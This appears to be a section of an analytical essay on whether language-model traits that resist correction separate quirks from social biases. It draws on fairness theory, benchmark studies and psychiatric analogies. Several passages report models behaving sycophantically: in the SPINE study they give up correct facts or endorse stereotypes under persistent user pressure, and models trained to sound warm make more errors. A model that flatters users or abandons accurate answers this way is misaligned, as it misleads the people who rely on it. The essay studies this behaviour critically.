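Entanglement has a theorem behind it. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, consider a program that makes yes-or-no predictions about members of two groups. Each group has a *base rate*, the share of its members for whom the right answer is yes. The program satisfies *demographic parity* if it predicts yes equally often in both groups. A program whose internal representation contains no information about the group does this automatically. For any program that satisfies demographic parity,

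error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ | base rate 1 − base rate 2 |

Each wrong prediction moves the number of predicted yeses in a group at most one away from the true number. So if the program predicts yes at the same rate q in both groups, its error rate in each group is at least the distance between q and that group's base rate. Whatever q is, those two distances add up to at least the difference between the base rates, so the two error rates do too.

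Suppose a program reads 100 biographies of women, 30 of them nurses, and 100 biographies of men, 10 of them nurses, and has to mark the nurses. The texts make everyone's job clear, so without the parity requirement it could get all 200 right. With the requirement, it has to mark the same number in each group, and these are the fewest errors it can make:

| Marked in each group | Errors among women | Errors among men |
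|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 0 | 20 |

The errors in every row add up to 20 percentage points, the gap between the base rates, so at least one group has at least half of the total error.

The groups in the proof don't have to be groups of people. In the comparisons from Anthropic described in section 2, people chose the longer answer about 58% of the time. If we sort those comparisons by whether the longer answer comes first, and "yes" means that people preferred the first answer, the base rates are 58% and 42%. If a reward model's verdicts don't depend on length, its error rates on the two sets must add up to at least 16 points, so with sets of equal size it can agree with people at most 92% of the time. This minimum error depends on how the trait correlates with the right answer, whatever the trait is about. When the order of two answers is random, coming first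 has no connection with being better, so the base rates are equal and the theorem sets no minimum error for ignoring position. The same is true of a gender stereotype that has no connection with the right answer.

But the theorem limits only the best possible program, and real ones are usually much worse. A reward model that already disagrees with people on 30% of the comparisons in each set has error rates that add up to 60 points, far above the limit of 16, so it may be able to ignore length without losing any accuracy. If it does lose some, the cause may be a poor correction method. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) points out that earlier studies of methods for removing group information mostly compared the methods with one another, which can't show how far any of them falls short of the best possible result. The evidence on language models, including the loss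 in mathematics described in section 6, has the same gap.

The accuracy lost also depends on what counts as a correction. Zhao and Gordon note that a different requirement, equal error rates in both groups, doesn't rule out a perfect program. The program in the example could meet this requirement by marking 30 women and 10 men.

Correcting a social bias may make a language model's predictions worse, but only slightly. Suppose that "The nurse laughed because" continues with "she" four times as often as with "he". A model that predicts an even split has an average loss of 0.69 on that pronoun, against 0.50 for one that has learned the true proportions. Its loss is higher only where nothing else in the text reveals the nurse's gender, and such cases are a tiny part of what it has to predict. So a social bias can track a real correlation and still be corrected with little increase in overall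 loss, a possibility that step 2 of the argument in section 1 does not account for.

Some entangled traits have nothing to do with social groups. Training a model to be warm makes it more sycophantic (Section 5) and also less accurate, according to The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors*. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The warm models were 60% more likely to give a wrong answer. Their error rate exceeded the original models' by 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness, but by only 5.2 points when the user was deferential. So a trait that looks stylistic can be entangled with accuracy, which developers want to keep.

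In other cases the reward favours the unwanted trait itself. The study that introduced *ELEPHANT*, the benchmark of social sycophancy from section 5, found that preference datasets reward this behaviour. In the same study, models given both sides of a moral conflict told each party that it wasn't in the wrong in 48% of cases.

### Built in or brought back

If a network's design produces a trait, every model with that design should tend to show it, and retraining should correct it less well than changing the design. Position bias is the best candidate for such a trait, although for model judges the link to design is still a hypothesis (see section 3).

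A habit shared by many models isn't enough evidence that their architecture causes it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that 27 of 44 models asked to pick a word answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. No known property of the attention mechanism favors that word. Shared data could explain the overlap, since the developers' training texts probably have material in common and some models learn from the output of others. To separate the effects of architecture and data, researchers would have to change one and keep the other fixed.

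Another explanation is that a correction can succeed completely in one model, but the trait returns in its successor because the new training data contains it. Mentions of goblins spread this way when OpenAI reused its models' answers as training examples. Stereotypes could return because every new model learns from human writing. This explanation predicts that quirks and social biases would both be easy to correct in each model but would need correcting again in each new one. A developer could test this by training two successors on the same data, with the trait filtered out for only one of them.

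### Effort and a clear objective

A trait should become rare, whether or not it is social, if developers train hard against it and can specify exactly what they want instead. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei et al., 2026) reports a pattern that fits this prediction. One language model played a user who is sure of something false and never concedes. This simulated user argued with the model under test for up to 25 turns, answering each reply with a new argument. It could choose from 24 tactics, made up of 23 fallacies, such as appeals to emotion, and plain disagreement. A judge scored how firmly the tested model held the correct position, and counted a *collapse* if the model asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

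Half of the 200 opening questions contained a false assumption about the world, for example that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. The other half were requests for advice based on a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in collapse.

| | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
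|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

All four models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because harmlessness training penalises models for endorsing stereotypes, while no equivalent objective teaches them to stick to a fact when a user keeps disputing it. Under the remediability criterion, we would expect developers to have had more trouble correcting the stereotypes.

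Tang and colleagues didn't test their explanation, and others are possible. One is that the models knew less about the facts. They failed to give the correct fact in their first reply to between 2% and 8% of the factual questions. These failures counted as collapses, but there were too few to explain the gap. The models may still have been less certain of the facts they did give. But ignorance can't be the main reason Gemini and DeepSeek gave in on facts, because the correct answer still appeared in their written reasoning in 83% of the cases that Tang and colleagues could check.

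The scoring is a more serious problem. One model advised a traveller to act as if all Vietnamese people were out to get him, but this didn't count as a collapse because the model never asserted the stereotype. Tang and colleagues recorded such discriminatory advice separately, and counting it would raise the collapse rates for stereotypes. The simulated user was Claude Sonnet 5, which has presumably had harmlessness training, so it may also have argued less well for stereotypes than for false facts.

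A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with examples that penalise stereotypes and one without. Tang and colleagues included a version of OLMo 3 7B that had only been through pretraining, which collapsed on just 8% of the stereotypes. But it often repeated the same reply whatever the user wrote, so the low rate doesn't show that it resisted.

Even if the explanation is right, the training has partly suppressed the stereotypes without removing them. GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed none of them within five turns and a fifth of them within 25. Also, the experiment measures how well past training holds under pressure, not how much training was needed to suppress the stereotypes.

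Effort helps only if developers can specify what training should reward. They can do so for position bias, where the target is the same verdict in both orders, and for pronoun bias, where the target is an even split wherever the text leaves gender open. "Not X but Y" has no such simple target, as section 4 described. By this explanation, position bias and pronoun bias are both easy to correct, although only pronoun bias is a social bias.

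If researchers assume that every stubborn trait was neglected and every corrected trait took hard work, no result could contradict the explanation based on developers' effort. To test it, they would have to measure effort separately, for example by the number of corrective examples or hours of training that a developer used for each trait.

### What happened to 50 published findings

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, followed far more traits over time. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the original tests on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to effect size against model release date and estimated how much of the original effect remained on 30 September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

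| Verdict | Number of findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Inventing references, abandoning a correct answer when challenged, more non-answers in Arabic than in English |
| Weakened | 17 | Residual social biases, judges' preference for longer answers, failure to reverse a learned fact |
| Persists | 8 | |
| Strengthened | 3 | Judges' preference for their own text, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

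The results don't divide neatly into quirks and social biases. Residual social biases and the preference for long answers received the same verdict. None of the three effects that grew is a social bias. The gap between Arabic and English is close to a social bias, since it affects people differently depending on their language, and it expired.

Two findings fit the criterion better. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, the tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years, while models stopped overcomplicating simple sums about six weeks after researchers described the habit. But these are two extreme cases out of 50 findings. The traits that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average, according to the same article. That average excludes traits that are still present, so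 it understates how long a typical trait lasts.

The increase was in one form of sycophancy, praise that follows a user's stated preference, and not in sycophancy as a whole. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception expired, including the finding that models readily abandon a correct answer. Yet Tang and colleagues saw recent models do this when pressed for longer, so a finding can expire on its original prompts while the disposition still shows in a harder test.

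The architectural explanation has limited support. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B, and Queen and Zou classify this failure to reverse a fact as a structural limit. The failure persisted, as the explanation predicts, but it became weaker.

Whether a trait survives from one release to the next doesn't show how strongly it resists correction. A model from 2026 is a new network, with different data and training from its 2023 predecessor. Similarly, a falling smoking rate in a town doesn't show that smokers find it easy to quit, because different people may live there now. A trait may disappear because models became more capable, without anyone having tried to correct it, and most of the expired findings were failures of capability. Another trait may last because nobody tried to correct it. Some developers may also have trained on the original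 prompts, which had been public for months or years, and widely cited faults probably get more of this training than obscure ones.

Comparisons across releases also mix several causes. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* finds that whether a model holds its position under pressure is linked to its generation, and how it does so is linked to the company that built it. But newer models often differ from older ones in size and training method too, so generation alone doesn't explain the difference. Sometimes outsiders can't even see what changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, tested one API endpoint (the address through which other software reaches a model) twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

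### A matched experiment

A fair test of the criterion has to correct quirks and social biases in the same model by the same method. Two studies do part of this. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had models choose between two candidates for a promotion, a loan or a university place. Swapping the candidates' genders and their order showed that most models slightly favoured women and also favoured whoever came first, so one set of prompts can measure both a social bias and a quirk. Rozado didn't retrain any model, but removing the field that stated gender reduced the preference for women without eliminating it, probably because the names still revealed gender.

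Apsel and Jones (section 6) applied one intervention, reasoning, to both kinds of association. It weakened social stereotypes in some models but did not weaken arbitrary word associations, which is the opposite of what the criterion predicts. However, reasoning doesn't change a model's weights, and the two kinds of association may not have been equally strong at the start.

The experiment suggested in Section 6 would train "not X but Y" and a gender stereotype out of the same model. This would leave one ambiguity. The "not X but Y" contrast is often useful, so a difference in how readily the two traits were corrected could come from entanglement as easily as from kind. Researchers could avoid this by planting the traits themselves. They might start with four copies of a model that has had no harmlessness training and teach each to assess loan applications. Two copies would learn to favour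 applications with an even reference number, and two to favour men. In each pair, the favoured feature would help to predict repayment in one copy's training data but not in the other's.

| | 50% repay, with or without the feature | 60% repay with the feature, 40% without |
|---|---|---|
| **Even reference number** | Quirk without entanglement | Entangled quirk |
| **Male applicant** | Social bias without entanglement | Entangled social bias |

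Training continues until each of the four copies favours its feature to the same degree, for example by approving 70% of applications that have it and 30% of those that don't. The researchers then give each copy the same correction, record any loss of accuracy, and check whether the trait returns, using the tests for removal from section 1.

If the criterion is right, the two social biases should be harder to remove than the two quirks. If entanglement matters instead, both traits in the right-hand column should be harder to remove, whatever their subject. The researchers could use the same set-up to test the other explanations. They could vary the number of corrective examples to test effort, train a successor on the corrected model's answers to test renewal, and replace the reference number with an application's place in the prompt to test architecture.

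Even with matched approval rates, a preference for men might return more often simply because pretraining gives a model many associations with men and hardly any with even reference numbers. Testing a third feature, such as owning a dog, would help check this, since people write a great deal about dogs but dog owners aren't a social group in the relevant sense.

One quirk and one bias would also be too few, because testing each on thousands of prompts would compare those two traits precisely but give almost no information about quirks and biases in general. In section 1's hypothetical case, where 90% of quirks and 20% of social biases are easy to correct, testing about eight traits of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the shares were 60% and 50%, researchers would need about 400 of each, and the difference would be too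 small to help a developer classify any particular trait.

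## Whether response to correction can mark a kind

Suppose researchers ran the matched experiment on hundreds of traits and found that social biases were, on average, harder to remove than quirks. This would show a difference between two groups, but the groups might still not be kinds in the sense that matters to a science. "Weed" is a useful word for gardeners, but weeds have little in common except that somebody doesn't want them. One may have shallow roots and another deep ones. By contrast, a chemist who has measured how well a few samples of copper conduct electricity can predict the result for other samples, because they all share a structure that makes them conduct.

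Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, traces this contrast to a puzzle in Locke. If every observed sample of a substance has some power because of its inner structure, we can expect the next sample to have that power only if we have reason to think its structure is similar. Sharing a name that people apply arbitrarily gives no such reason. For Boyd, a kind that supports predictions is a cluster of properties that the world's causal structure holds together. No single property has to be present in every member, and people discover which properties belong in the cluster by investigation.

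By this standard, "quirk" looks a lot like "weed". Section 1 defines quirks only by what they lack, such as intention and harm, not by a shared cause. Knowing how to filter mentions of goblins out of training data doesn't help make a model judge ignore the order of two answers.

"Social bias" has a somewhat better claim to be a kind, because models learn many stereotypes in the same way, from regularities in human text. Boyd also allows groupings defined in social terms to be kinds if they help explain or predict things. But models pick up the prominence of black sheep in the same way, and that isn't a social bias. It has also been hard so far to predict how one social bias will behave from how another does. The word swaps that reduced gender bias in BERT didn't reliably reduce racial or religious bias, though this may be because there were too few suitable word pairs.

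Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that even after finding the causes, people still have to decide which mechanisms define a kind and when two mechanisms are of the same type. Length bias and sycophancy, for instance, can both arise because raters reward something that often accompanies a good answer. They share a mechanism under that broad description but have different ones under a more detailed description.

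If a correction affects one trait and spares another, that doesn't settle whether the two are different kinds either. Neuroscientists split memory into several kinds partly because brain damage can disrupt one and leave another intact. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* warns that an argument that looks similar would split a person into many selves, and holds that only some dissociations justify a split. In section 5, editing a few neurons stopped a model from siding with users about philosophy but made it side with them more about politics. If every such result marked a new kind, there could be a separate kind of sycophancy for each topic.

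Boyd also discusses an objection from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who doubts that social categories are natural kinds because classifying people changes how they behave. Something similar could happen with language models, even if they don't know how they are classified. Once researchers call a habit a social bias, developers may train against it, which would make it easier to suppress in later tests. The labels could therefore cause part of any measured difference between quirks and social biases.

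### A difference of kind or of degree

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about whether their diagnoses mark separate conditions or regions on a continuum. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, propose a test that works even when nobody knows the causes. Two syndromes are separate if there is a *zone of rarity* between them, a range where few cases fall. They can still be separate if a few cases do fall there. For example, some people have only part of the extra chromosome that defines Down's syndrome, but they are rare compared with those who have all of it.

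To apply the test to language models, researchers could give 200 traits the same type of correction and record how many training examples each one needs. If most traits needed either about 50 examples or about 5,000, with few in between, that would support dividing them into two groups. If the numbers were spread evenly, any line between easy and hard would be drawn for convenience, like the line between normal and high blood pressure.

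A distribution with one hump wouldn't rule out two kinds, however. When two groups of equal size follow bell curves of equal width, their combined distribution has two humps only if the averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Kendell and Jablensky mention a method by the psychologist Paul Meehl that gets around this by using several measures at once. Suppose there are two kinds of trait, and that within each kind the accuracy lost to a correction is unrelated to how often the trait returns. In any batch of traits where a share p belongs to the hard kind,

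covariance of the two measures = p × (1 − p) × (difference in accuracy loss) × (difference in return rate)

Suppose that correcting a hard trait lowers accuracy by 4 points more than correcting an easy one, and that hard traits return 30 percentage points more often. The covariance between accuracy loss and rate of return is then 30 in a batch that is half hard traits, about 11 in a batch that is one-tenth hard, and zero in a batch of only one kind. Researchers could sort the traits into batches by the number of examples needed to correct them. The covariance should peak in the middle batches if there are two kinds, and stay roughly level if there is a continuum.

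Even if learned dispositions fell into two clear clusters by ease of correction, this would support the remediability criterion only if one cluster held mostly quirks and the other mostly social biases. The clusters might instead separate entangled traits from isolated ones.

Nobody has data like this for language models yet. The closest comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose correction made a large difference to two of five features of answers and a small difference to the other three (section 2). With only five features, a gap like that could easily arise by chance, and none of the five is a social bias. Psychiatry has more data but still no firm answer. Kendell and Jablensky report that most attempts to find natural boundaries between related syndromes failed, but also that researchers had rarely done the right studies.

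### Sorting patients by what a drug does

Psychiatry also has a well-known precedent for sorting conditions by how they respond to treatment. Between 1958 and 1961, Donald Klein and Max Fink gave imipramine, then a new drug, to patients at Hillside Hospital in New York. Klein and Fink (1962), in *Psychiatric Reaction Patterns to Imipramine*, grouped 180 of them by how their behaviour changed on the drug instead of by diagnosis. One group had sudden panic attacks, with palpitations and a feeling of impending death, and could no longer travel alone. Sedatives and another class of drugs, phenothiazines, hadn't helped them. On imipramine the attacks stopped, but the patients still dreaded another one and needed a lot of persuasion before they changed their habits.

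Callard (2016) recounts in *The Intimate Geographies of Panic Disorder* that psychoanalysts of Klein's time treated anxiety as a single thing. Klein reasoned that if a drug stops one part of anxiety but not another, the two parts must be separate things. In 1964 he described two anxiety syndromes that respond to drugs, according to INHN's *Thomas A. Ban*, and he later called his method "pharmacological dissection". Panic disorder entered the American diagnostic manual in 1980.

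Whether a patient seemed to have responded depended on which signs people looked at. Callard retells Klein's story of an early patient who still complained of anguish after several weeks on imipramine. The patient, his therapist and the therapist's supervisor all thought nothing had changed. Then a nurse pointed out that he no longer ran to the nurses every few hours feeling as though he were dying.

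Patients who responded to the drug in the same way also resembled one another before treatment, as Boyd's account would lead us to expect of members of a kind. But the researchers judged both the response and the resemblance from the same records, which weakens the evidence. Klein later cited more independent support from a 1967 study, in which lactate infusions brought on panic attacks in people who already had spontaneous ones but rarely in anyone else.

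The patients who didn't respond to imipramine were a much more mixed group. Klein and Fink saw no change in 40 of the 180 and had to divide these into several subgroups, including people with rapidly shifting emotions, people preoccupied with bodily complaints and people with obsessional thoughts. "Hard to correct" may likewise be a leftover category. Sycophancy and the overuse of "not X but Y" could both be hard to correct for quite different reasons.

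The standard objection to pharmacological dissection is that one drug helps many conditions and one condition responds to many drugs. Gorman, Kent and Coplan, in *Current and Emerging Therapeutics of Anxiety and Stress Disorders*, describe how the early contrasts broke down. Psychiatrists had believed that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, relieved other anxiety disorders but not panic. A trial with more than 1,000 patients in 14 countries then found that the benzodiazepine alprazolam worked about as well for panic as imipramine did. Antidepressants proved effective for panic disorder, social anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and generalised anxiety. Drug response alone might now suggest that anxiety and depression are variants of one condition, but Gorman and colleagues think this is probably also too simple.

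Panic disorder remained a diagnosis after the contrast in drug response no longer held, so its status can't depend on that contrast. Other psychiatrists had already proposed combining several kinds of evidence. *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (Robins and Guze, 1970) lists five: clinical description, laboratory studies, exclusion of other disorders, follow-up of patients, and studies of their families. Kenneth Kendler added response to treatment in 1980, as one item among many.

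In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, a recent philosophical account, de Canson similarly argues that a disease's mechanism explains why its symptoms, biological signature, prognosis and response to treatment tend to occur together. On this view, response to treatment is a sign of the mechanism, and doctors can be wrong about how a disease responds without being wrong about the disease.

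Most of the five tests have rough counterparts for language models. Researchers can describe when a trait appears, look for its basis in the network, check that it isn't another trait under a new name, and follow it through further training. In place of a family study, they can look for the trait in other models trained from the same base or on the same data. But passing such tests wouldn't prove that a trait belongs to a separate kind. Kendell and Jablensky point out that a disorder can run in families even if no sharp boundary separates it from similar disorders.

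### Where the comparison with patients fails

Klein could learn something from imipramine's selective effect because nobody had designed the drug to stop panic attacks and leave the dread of them in place. The effect was unexpected, so it needed an explanation. By contrast, a developer who fine-tunes a model on 300 answers without the word "tapestry" has designed the correction to target that trait, so success mostly shows that the examples were good. A closer counterpart to imipramine is an intervention that isn't aimed at the trait, such as having a model reason before it answers. The selective effect of reasoning on social stereotypes (section 6) is informative in the same way, though it counts against the criterion.

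A psychiatrist can compare thousands of people who have the same condition. Researchers who sort language models' traits by ease of correction may have only a few models in which a given trait has been studied. They also can't safely assume that the trait has the same basis in each model. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base can give in to users on different questions.

In other ways models are far easier to study than patients. Researchers can copy a model, try a different correction on each copy and start again if one goes wrong. They can plant a trait whose cause they know. If they have access to the weights, they can also search them directly for a trait's basis. Klein inferred a cause from a response because he had little other evidence, but researchers with access to a model's weights and training data have much more.

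### Three repairs

A defender of the criterion could count only deep removal as correction. This would raise the standard in step 3 of the argument and leave the claims about quirks and social biases in steps 1 and 2 unchanged. Social biases might then be hard to correct again, but the stricter standard also rules out the easy corrections of quirks (section 6). "Hard to correct" would describe nearly every trait, so it couldn't separate the two groups.

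Deep removal also exposes a gap in step 3, which moves from "nothing depends on this trait" to "this trait is easy to remove". Nothing in a house depends on old paint, but stripping it can take days. Similarly, a useless habit might have its basis scattered across many layers of a network, so that removing it would do no damage but take a lot of effort. Such a habit would not meet the definition of easy correction in section 1, which limits resources as well as side effects.

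The defender can also repair step 1 by saying, whenever a quirk proves stubborn, that it was never arbitrary and so was never a quirk. People have given this reply about both length bias and sycophancy, and in both cases it was partly right. But if the defender always gives this reply, no stubborn quirk could count against the criterion, which makes the criterion circular.

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to measure arbitrariness before they attempt any correction. They could adapt the counterfactual test that Joshi and colleagues used (section 1) by changing the feature, keeping everything else the same, and asking people whether the answer got better or worse. Position bias would count as fully arbitrary and most mentions of goblins as nearly so. "Not X but Y" would count as less arbitrary, because deleting the rejected half would often lose something (section 4). The repaired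 criterion then predicts that a determined attempt at fine-tuning should correct position bias. If it didn't, nobody could defend the criterion by saying that position was relevant all along.

But some social biases would pass the same test. In a story that leaves a nurse's gender open, changing "she" to "he" makes the story no better or worse, so defaulting to "she" counts as arbitrary, even though it tracks a real correlation in text. Sorting by arbitrariness would therefore group this default with position bias and would no longer match the division between quirks and social biases.

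The most promising repair keeps step 3 but replaces that two-way division with degrees of entanglement. The more a trait is tied to what a model needs or is rewarded for, the harder it should be to correct without doing damage, whatever the trait is about. Steps 1 and 2 become rough generalisations that may fail in any particular case. Researchers can test the prediction if they estimate entanglement before making the correction, for instance from how often the preferred answers in the training data show the trait. Estimating it from the damage a correction does would make the reasoning circular again.

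This version has problems too. Entanglement comes in degrees, so it provides no natural line between two kinds. It also depends on the training as well as the trait. Mentions of goblins were tied to a reward until OpenAI withdrew it, which would have made the habit less entangled without changing the habit itself. A network's architecture or new training data can also preserve a trait (section 7), so some traits with little entanglement will still be hard to remove.

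### Ease of correction as evidence

The strongest defence of the criterion is that ease of correction may be weak evidence about what causes a trait, even if it doesn't define a kind. Klein and Fink's figures show how weak such evidence can be. Doctors judged imipramine worth using for about 79% of patients with affective disorders (mainly depression) and 51% of those with schizophrenia. A good response therefore multiplied the odds of an affective disorder by only about 1.5.

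In an invented example, a developer finds a strange new habit in a model and considers three possible causes. The habit may be an accident that nothing else depends on, it may be entangled with something that training rewards, or the architecture may produce it. The developer assigns each cause a starting probability and estimates how likely light fine-tuning would be to correct the habit if that were the cause. If the fine-tuning works, the developer multiplies the two numbers for each cause and rescales the results to add up to 100% to get the updated probabilities.

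| Cause | Starting probability | Chance that fine-tuning works | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated accident | 50% | 80% | 74% | 22% |
| Entanglement | 40% | 30% | 22% | 61% |
| Architecture | 10% | 20% | 4% | 17% |

The attempt gives evidence about the cause. To infer the *kind* of trait from it, the developer also needs to know how common social biases are among traits with each cause. Suppose they make up 20% of isolated accidents, 30% of entangled traits and none of the traits due to architecture, and that once the cause is known, ease of correction gives no further evidence about whether a trait is a social bias. The probability that the new habit is a social bias starts at 22%, then falls to 21% if fine-tuning works or rises to 23% if it fails. The attempt is therefore almost useless for telling whether the habit is a social bias.

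A defender of the criterion might object that these shares assume it is wrong, since step 2 implies that social biases are rare among isolated accidents and common among entangled traits. With shares of 5% and 50%, the probability that a trait is a social bias again starts at about 22%, then falls to 15% if correction succeeds and rises to 32% if it fails. The outcome of correction does shift the probability, but even on these assumptions, chosen to suit the criterion, a trait that resists correction is about twice as likely not to be a social bias as to be one.

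The developer may also have better evidence. Suppose that the preferred answers in the training data show the habit unusually often in 80% of cases of entanglement and in 20% of cases with either of the other causes. Finding this pattern raises the probability of entanglement from 40% to 73%, a larger increase than failed fine-tuning produces, and the developer can look for it before trying any fine-tuning. As in diagnosis, combining independent signs gives stronger evidence. The two findings together raise the probability to 86%, provided that they are independent once the cause is known.

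### Why harm is a separate question

These probabilities don't measure harm. A lender's model might mark down applicants with certain surnames, and an afternoon of fine-tuning might fix it, but everyone it had already turned down would still have gone without a loan. A model's overuse of "rather than" may survive years of attempts to correct it and do no worse than annoy readers. As with sycophancy (section 5), the harm lies in what the answers do to people, however hard it is to change the weights.

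Ease of correction does matter when a developer decides what to do about a harm, because it affects how much effort a fix takes, while the harm determines how much the fix would help. A serious bias that is easy to fix should be a top priority, and a developer who leaves it in place has less of an excuse than one who faces a difficult fix. Treating ease of correction as a sign of harmlessness would give the same bias the lowest priority.

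Keeping harm separate also explains why "social bias" can remain a good category even if it isn't a kind in Boyd's sense. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* describes *practical kinds*, which people define for their usefulness and whose members need not share a cause. Kendell and Jablensky similarly separate a diagnosis's validity, which for them requires a natural boundary, from its utility, which varies with who uses it and for what. An auditor checking whether a model treats applicants differently by race needs a category based on how people are treated, while an engineer choosing a correction needs one based on causes, which may include both a gender stereotype and a tendency to use bulleted lists.
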